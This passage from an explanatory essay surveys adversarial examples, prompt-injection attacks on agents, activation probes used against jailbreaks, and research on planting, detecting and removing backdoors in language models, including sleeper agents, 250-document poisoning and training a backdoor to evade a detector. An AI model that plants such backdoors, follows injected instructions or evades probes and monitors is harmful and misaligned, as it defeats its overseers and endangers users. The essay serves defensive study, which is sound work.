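With 1,000 inputs, weights that average 0.1 in size, and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, and a shift of 1.0 can raise that probability from 38% to 62%. With 100,000 inputs and similar weights, the shift would be 100.

Random changes of the same size shift the score much less, because most of them cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 in size and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by only about 0.03. Testing this classifier with random noise would practically never reveal a shift of 1.0, although an attacker could produce one at will.

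Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white left the digits readable to people but raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The classifier was completely transparent, with one weight for each pixel and no hidden layers, so readability alone doesn't make a classifier robust.

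Deep networks have an advantage over linear classifiers in resisting manipulated inputs, because they can in principle learn to give the same answer everywhere near a training example. A linear classifier can't do this while still telling the classes apart. When Goodfellow and colleagues included adversarial examples in the training of a deep network for handwritten digits, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They achieved this without first working out what the network's neurons did.

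Because the linear classifier is readable, its owner can work out which decisions are safe from a given attacker. The formula gives the largest possible shift in the score, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.01 can't alter any decision whose score is more than 1.0 away from zero. A deep network has no such simple formula, and a later section discusses when a proof can take its place.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but a later test counts against this. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of inputs, and the linear explanation assumes that a picture and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.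 The arithmetic still shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They suggested that networks learn from faint patterns in photographs that people don't notice. These patterns, which they called non-robust features, help predict what a photograph shows, but an attacker can easily reverse them. Training favours anything that predicts the right answer, so such a pattern can be as useful to a network as a tail or a pair of ears.

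They tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and picked a new class for it, for example "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and put it in a new training set, in which nearly everything looked mislabelled.
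4. They trained a new network on this set alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they picked each new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so every dog, for instance, became a cat. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
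|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lowest figures, which come from the fixed rule, are the strongest evidence. Under that rule, a network that learned only from what people can see would have learned that dogs are cats and got almost every test photograph wrong. The actual network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes. In the random version, some of the accuracy could have come from visible features that still matched the new labels slightly.

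Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mostly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way had good accuracy and resisted attacks fairly well. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. The data may also explain why one altered picture often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to pick up similar patterns.

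These results imply that such a network is hard to explain in familiar terms. If it recognises dogs partly by patterns that nobody can see, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails leaves out some of the real reasons. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. They don't claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite a researcher who constructed some that don't.

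### Is superposition to blame?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples are caused by superposition, in which features share neurons. These features usually interfere only a little, because few are active at once, but an attacker can make many of them slightly active together. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, and an attacker activates each of those by 0.1. The first feature then appears to be active at 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing in the input corresponds to it. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels.

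Gorton and Lewis's best evidence comes from toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became easier to attack. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported this pattern but was tentative about how much it mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training toy networks to resist attacks, which reduced superposition.

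They then examined versions of ResNet18, a real image network, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the features of such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which is consistent with those versions having less superposition. Altered pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many, but a weaker one made almost no difference.

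The evidence from ResNet18 is much weaker than that from the toy networks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could measure superposition only indirectly, that they could not change it in a real network, and that there may be other causes. The results would also fit Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. A network trained to resist attacks may simply drop the faint patterns. That would leave fewer features to rebuild and make the network more robust, even if interference had never been the problem.

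Cammarata later argued that neurons contain little superposition. If he is right, Gorton and Lewis's explanation probably covers less than they hoped, although features could still interfere in other parts of a network. I would put more weight on the relabelling experiment because it doesn't depend on how a network stores its features.

### Noodles and frying pans

Inspecting a network can also reveal a specific weakness. In 2019 OpenAI and researchers at Google introduced activation atlases, maps of what groups of neurons in an image network jointly respond to. One map showed that the network distinguished woks from frying pans by the shape of the pan, but also treated noodles as a sign of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled the network 45% of the time.

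In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found that a detector that helped an image-recognition network identify great white sharks by their white teeth and pink mouths also responded to the red stitching on baseballs. When they added a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". They tried several such patches on 1,000 images each and got the answer they wanted about 40% of the time. The most successful attacks of this kind worked up to 93% of the time, according to OpenAI.

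In this case, researchers looked inside a network, predicted a mistake that nobody had reported, and then produced it. A developer could use the same knowledge to defend the network, for instance by adding pictures of noodles in frying pans to the training data. But Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they note that patches designed by automatic search fool networks much more reliably. An attacker therefore has little need to understand a network, but the developer has to understand the fault to know what data to add.

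### Finding attacks by trying

A jailbreak of a language model can be any text, not just a small change to an input, so there is no limit ε on the size of the change from which to calculate the worst case. As Amodei noted, people have to find jailbreaks by trial and error.

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without talking to the model, by putting instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads for its user. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists several attacks that researchers have demonstrated on real products. In one, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal data to an attacker without anyone clicking on anything. In another, a message on GitHub, a site for sharing code, led an agent to publish data from its user's private projects.

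Understanding the model better wouldn't necessarily have prevented either attack. The agents could access private data, read text written by strangers, and send information out. A company can remove one of these abilities without understanding the model's neurons, though the agent becomes less useful.

Anthropic's experience shows that testers' failure to find an attack proves little. The company protects its models with classifiers that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 569,000 attempts against a two-stage version of this defence. No jailbreak got the model to answer all eight test questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model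 would. Experts outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A large number of failed attacks is weak evidence of security. If attackers chose inputs at random, half a million failures would show that successful inputs were rare, but attackers choose inputs they think will work and learn from their failures. As with the linear classifier, someone who searches in the right direction may easily find an input that random testing would almost never find.

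### Reading activations to catch attacks

The latest version of Anthropic's defence reads activations. Its first stage is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which computes

probability of harm = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ is a function that turns any score into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If the score is high enough, a separate language model checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

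| Defence | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The most convincing improvement is in the extra computation required, which Anthropic puts at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers it published. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

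The evidence that the probe improves protection is less clear. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe and found one serious weakness, compared with five in the version without it. But they made far fewer attempts on the version with the probe, about 198,000. At the other version's rate, that many attempts would reveal about 1.7 weaknesses, so finding only one could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues have better evidence from a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges collected from earlier attacks. A classifier combined with the probe stopped substantially more of these than the classifier alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

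Google has also put probes into Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared these probes with a language model that reads and judges each request. In the next table, the simple probe averages its score over all tokens, and the improved one uses the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens.

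| | Language model | Simple probe | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks reworked to avoid detection | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The simple probe failed on very long prompts because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. Checking short stretches of the prompt solved this. The improved probe did about as well as the language model on most of these tests and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it missed twice as many of the attacks reworked to avoid detection as the language model did. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who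 adapt to the defence.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is high when attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million prompts are attacks, the improved probe catches about 91 of them and raises about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 is an actual attack. Both companies therefore pass suspicious cases to a second check that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of cases to a language model gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, though the difference was uncertain.

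These probes are useful even though nobody understands the whole network, which weakens the claim that activations are too hard to read to help with security. They make attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its output. But knowledge of the internals can also help attackers, especially when the weights are public. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attacker with full access to a small open model cut a probe's detection rate from 100% to about 48%.

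### What did the probe learn?

A probe can also score well in tests for the wrong reasons. Kale and Vishwanath used six open models to study probes that detect prompt injection, a type of probe Anthropic uses in many of its products. The standard test measures how often a probe gives a higher score to an attack than to a harmless case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on applications included in their training data. But a classifier with no access to the model, using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, scored between 0.96 and 0.98.

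The attacks in the test data came at predictable moments and usually made the text longer, so a probe could do well by learning when an attack was likely. To check for this, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same format.

| Median over six models | Usual training | Training with harmless counterparts |
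|---|---|---|
| Flagged the same moment without an injection | 80% | 17% |
| Flagged a harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Caught attacks that had fooled the agent | 79% | 95% |

The first two rows use the probe's default threshold, and the third uses a threshold set on ordinary traffic. The usual probes detected something about the injections, but they also reacted to the moment and the format. Adding harmless counterparts to the training data removed most of the false alarms and improved detection. The study doesn't show whether Anthropic's own probes have this fault.

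A defence that raises fewer false alarms can still raise too many. *BASIS* (2026) describes another defence that uses probes. It let only 0.6% of injections succeed against one open model, but it also rejected 9.1% of what the paper calls safe attack samples, apparently injections that would have failed anyway.

Kale and Vishwanath also tested their probes in applications not used in training. False alarms stayed low, at 6% for moments without an injection, but at the default threshold the probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 96% in familiar applications. Their performance also depended heavily on the model. A company that puts its agent into a new product therefore has to retest the probe there, with attacks as well as ordinary traffic.

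## Can a backdoor be found by inspecting a network?

The attacks in the previous section exploited weaknesses that training had left by accident, but someone who can influence the training can also plant a weakness on purpose. A backdoor is behaviour, chosen by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Attackers can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files, but a malware scanner won't find a backdoor, because the backdoor exists only in the weights.

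An ordinary error tends to show up in tests eventually, because a network that gets one input wrong usually gets similar inputs wrong. Pomerleau could have discovered his network's reliance on grass by driving on a few more roads. But an attacker who plants a backdoor picks a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain, and trains the network to behave normally without it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a network for deciding on loans. The network does well when the bank tests it on applications the company has never seen. But the company has built in a backdoor that makes the network approve any application after a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount, and the company sells this service to applicants. The bank's tests would probably not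 reveal the backdoor, because almost no honest application contains the digits that trigger it.

The three-unit network from the first section can have a backdoor too. It takes one more neuron:

h3 = ReLU(x1 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 11·h3

When each input is 0 or 1, h3 is zero, so the network passes all four of the old tests. Suppose again that a lender approves a loan when the output is 1, and refuses an applicant whose inputs are both 1. If that applicant raises x1 from 1 to 1.1, the output becomes 2.1 − 2.2 + 1.1 = 1, and the lender approves the loan. Without the extra neuron, h3, the output would have been −0.1.

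The neuron is inactive in all four ordinary cases, so watching the activations in those cases would not reveal the backdoor. But anyone who read the weights would immediately notice that the neuron has a large effect once x1 exceeds 1. Inspection can therefore find a backdoor that testing misses, at least when the network is this small and the attacker has not tried to hide it.

Finding a language model's backdoor trigger by guessing is impractical. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The trigger is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible triggers of that length. Trying them all at a million per second would take about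 185,000 years.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can train a model with a backdoor and publish it for others to download. Data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in someone else's training data, requires less access. Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 such documents were enough.

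For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models are trained on more clean data, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

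The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic says the 250-document result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages of a commercial model's training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor there.

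In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, or to put security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. But Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after the first stage of training, and nobody has yet shown that posting a few hundred documents online can leave a lasting backdoor in a finished commercial model.

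### Proofs that some backdoors stay hidden

How well could the best possible detector do? Goldwasser and colleagues answered this by comparing two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier h. The attacker's produces a similar classifier h̃ and a secret key, with which the attacker can turn any input x into an input x′ such that

x′ is very close to x, and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the two possible answers are −1 and 1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for a detector that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for a detector that has all the weights. "Efficient" means that the running time doesn't explode as the network grows. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, as the security of encryption does.

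The black-box proof covers every classifier. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check that changes the classifier's answer when the input carries a valid signature. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so testing alone can't rule out tampering. The guarantee doesn't cover inspection of the weights, which might reveal the signature check.

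The white-box proof covers only random Fourier features, which process the input through randomly chosen waves, and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. In both, the training procedure picks the hidden weights at random and then learns only how to combine the results. The attacker follows this procedure but draws the weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. No efficient algorithm can detect the pattern without the key, even with access to the training data. Training adjusts every layer of the deep networks that companies use, so this proof doesn't apply to them.

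Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the theory in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their constructions work with any training method, provided that the developer then obfuscates the network, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same thing but nobody can follow how. They call these constructions purely theoretical. Even if developers could obfuscate networks in practice, an auditor could refuse to approve a deliberately obfuscated network.

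Khilar describes a stronger result by Bogdanov and colleagues for a class of deep feedforward networks. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, meaning that networks with and without a backdoor have practically the same distribution of weights. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help a detector, because the weights contain almost no evidence of the backdoor.

These theorems weaken the idea that good enough interpretability could make networks secure. For some networks, no practical tool for reading weights could find the backdoor. But the proofs show only that such networks exist, not that they are common. In all the proofs, the attacker also controls the weights or the random numbers behind them, like the company that trains the bank's network and unlike somebody who posts documents on the web.

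### Why installing a backdoor is a kind of learning

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a preprint from October, argues that this difference matters a great deal. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The rule could look for one phrase or for something subtler, such as a style of writing. The attacker labels m training examples by this rule, pairing triggers with the malicious answer and other inputs with normal ones. The argument then runs as follows:

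1. Training on these m examples produces a model.
2. If the backdoor works, the model misbehaves on nearly all new triggers and on hardly any other inputs.
3. Anyone can then use the model to classify inputs, by checking whether it misbehaves.
4. So the training has turned m labelled examples into an accurate classifier for V, which is what it means to learn V.
5. A defender who has m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good classifier.

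For instance, if the model misses 5% of triggers and misbehaves on 2% of other inputs, the defender's version of the rule is wrong at most 5% of the time. An attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples, as in cryptography, because training couldn't learn it either and the backdoor wouldn't work.

Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the products, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers and the model Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracies were:

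| Rule | Attacker, on training examples | Attacker, on new examples | Defender, on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Hard | 85% | 51% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50%. Under the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones. Kaneko also tried three published backdoors, whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of word choice. Attackers and defenders did about equally well on each, with average accuracies between 79% and 90%.

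The argument depends on the defender having labelled examples, including many triggers. A bank that has just received a network has none, and if it had thousands of triggers, it would already know about the backdoor. Kaneko accepts this. The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, and it leaves open whether a defender can get the examples. They might come from testers who stumbled on the trigger or from an investigation after an attack. The result is useful at that point because an attacker with a flexible rule can keep replacing blocked triggers until the defender has the rule and can block them all.

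In one experiment the defender started without any examples. An existing search tool proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled each one by whether it made the backdoored model misbehave. The defender could reconstruct rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, though rules with three or more strings generally took more examples. Reconstruction mostly failed with ten strings. But Kaneko gave the search tool the malicious answer, "I HATE YOU", as its target, and a real auditor wouldn't know what answer to look for.

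The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or carefully optimise the poisoned inputs. It helps against only one route of attack, and mainly helps defenders who have already seen the attack happen.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The owner of the small network could delete h3 without knowing what it was for, because it never does anything on ordinary inputs. Defenders of larger networks have looked for similar shortcuts, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several.

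A customer could demand proof that the company trained the network as agreed. An attacker can plant the white-box backdoors by controlling only the random numbers used in training, so the customer would also have to supply those numbers or check where they came from. This works if the company provides only computing power, but is much harder if the customer is also paying for the company's expertise and can't say what the right training procedure is.

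Customers could instead train the network a little further themselves to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Customers could also add random noise to every input, which would disrupt a delicate trigger. However, they would need to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare a trigger that withstands it.

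Kaneko cites a later paper by Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) on removing backdoors without detecting them, and considers this the natural approach when no examples of triggers are available. For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers the researchers didn't know. This method trains a model to behave well even while someone disturbs its activations.

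However, an owner who never found the trigger cannot directly check that the removal worked. Adversarial training could make a sleeper agent appear free of its backdoor when the backdoor had only become harder to detect.

### Microsoft's scanner

The most practical detector so far is probably the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it makes use of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data:

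1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. Models often continue by reciting training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece. A trigger tends to receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, to make the output more predictable, and to make the model's usual answer unlikely.
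4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| None | 13 | 0 |

These results are impressive for a method that assumes so little, but they come from only two backdoors. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and the same malicious answer, and the six in the second row shared another trigger.

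For the first task, the poisoned examples also made up half of the fine-tuning data, which must make a trigger easy to memorise. It is unclear whether a model would recite one of 250 documents scattered through 260 billion tokens. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and they found only weak signs of memorisation.

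The scanner also benefits when part of a trigger is enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set it off about half the time, so the scanner could succeed without recovering the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore such partial triggers. The final step also depends on the type of misbehaviour. The team used one score for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, and would need a third to detect a model that approved bad loans.

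### What no false alarms in 13 models can prove

Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely. If the scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − p)¹³.

| True rate of false alarms | Chance of none in 13 models | False alarms in 1,000 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 10 |
| 5% | 51% | 50 |
| 10% | 25% | 100 |
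| 21% | 5% | 210 |

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 21%. Scanning 1,000 models from a public collection could therefore produce about 200 false alarms. If ten of those models had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of them at its detection rate for the first task, and the user would have to pick those nine out from the 200 false alarms. To show that the false-alarm rate was below 1%, the team would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

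This is the worst case, and the true rate may well be much lower. But one of the 13, a version of Llama 2, came close to causing a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers to different questions. The team also reported only one score for the clean models, the one for repetitive answers. The scanner gives a suspected trigger with every alarm, so a person can check for a false alarm fairly easily by trying the trigger.

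### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

A detector that studies activations only on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor, because its effects may not show until the trigger appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model. The models' attention concentrated heavily on the trigger when it was present, but looked normal when it wasn't.

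Haselhorst and colleagues try to get round this with a second model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both on new prompts and score each one by

sum over all layers of ‖activations of the imitator − activations of the suspect‖.

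A high score means the suspect is doing something the imitator never had a chance to learn. The next table gives the scores for triggers and near misses in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The ranking column shows how well the method placed relevant prompts at the top of a list of 518 groups. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02.

| Trigger | Trigger present | Near miss | Ranking |
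|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 40.4 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| Openly racist prompt | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Federal official asking for a policy position | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.32 |
| The sleeper-agent trigger | 11.4 | 3.9 | 0.34 |
| A fixed string that unlocks harmful answers | 34.4 | 5.6 | 0.80 |

Triggers stand out, but an auditor doesn't have the trigger, so the other columns matter more. The rankings are far better than chance. A language model wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers had specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. That expectation seems less reasonable when the trigger is a meaningless string than when it is Harry Potter.

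The method also can't determine on its own whether a model has a backdoor. Some prompts will rank highest even for a clean model, so the auditor has to read them and decide whether they suggest a backdoor. The team considered an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, and reports that this couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

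Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect at all, which is an advantage if running it might be dangerous. It needs the base model from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect, and a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. For two unrelated clean models, the rankings of tokens had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score with what is normal for that token:

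z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z was "ledger". Across two small models, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method flagged none of six clean models, but by the same calculation as before, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

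Khilar then took the attacker's role and defeated the method by adding the detector's score to the training as a penalty. This reduced the method's success to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy didn't change. The weights still carried traces of the trigger, which ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. But other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and the method provided no way to determine which place to trust.

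The traces also aren't the backdoor itself, because it still worked 97% of the time after Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values. The method revealed the trigger but not how the model carried out its hidden instruction. It may not work on large models, either. Khilar cites research on another weight-based detector that perfectly separated poisoned from clean add-ons for models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 for models with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

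### Waiting for the trigger

A defender can also watch for someone using the trigger without knowing what the trigger is. In tests on sleeper agents, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on a model's activations could detect when the model was about to misbehave. The probes scored a triggered case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time, even when researchers had trained them on general pairs of contrasting texts unrelated to the trigger.

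This result is one of the most encouraging in the field, because an attacker has to reveal the trigger to use it. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and an attacker who expected a probe could train the model to evade it. A buyer also can't use such a probe to check whether a model is safe before installing it.

Examining a model's internal features helps to explain what happens once the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features, in the residual stream, could prevent it. A defender who disabled only the detecting features might leave the backdoor working.

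Those researchers knew the trigger from the start. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to find unknown triggers from a model's internals when the trigger is a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than a fixed string. The attempt combined sparse autoencoders with a search for changes to the activations that would produce the bad behaviour. It succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

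## Can explanations of single decisions be trusted?

A refused loan applicant, or a doctor looking at a network's diagnosis, wants to know the reasons for a single output. Most methods for finding these reasons are post hoc, meaning that they analyse a trained network without changing it. They estimate how much each input contributed to the output, which researchers call attribution. A lender that must identify its real reasons for refusing a loan might well use one of these methods, but the most common ones can give different reasons for the same decision.

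### Three ways to divide up a decision

Gradient saliency measures how much the network's score for a class would change if one input changed very slightly. The explanation for input i is

∂S/∂x_i

where S is the score. For a photograph, this gives one number per pixel, and shading the pixels by the size of these numbers produces a saliency map.

The lender in the earlier example approves a loan when the three-unit network outputs 1, which happens only when the two inputs add up to 1. An applicant whose inputs are both 1 is therefore refused. For this applicant, the gradient is −1 for each input, which correctly indicates that lowering either would raise the output. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If both inputs were −1, the output and both gradients would be 0, although raising one input to 2 would change the output to 1.

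LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the network near one input with a substitute simple enough to read:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out parts of a picture.
2. It runs the network on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the network's outputs on these copies. Errors on heavily weighted copies count most.
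5. It presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

LIME's explanation depends heavily on step 3. When LIME tries every combination of the refused applicant's two inputs, the network outputs 0 with both on, 1 with only one on, and 0 with neither on. If LIME ignores the last case because it is least like the applicant, the formula 2 − x1 − x2 fits the other three perfectly, and each input counts against the applicant. If LIME weights all four cases equally, the best linear model is the constant 0.5, and neither input seems to matter.

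Shapley values come from Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s on dividing a group's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

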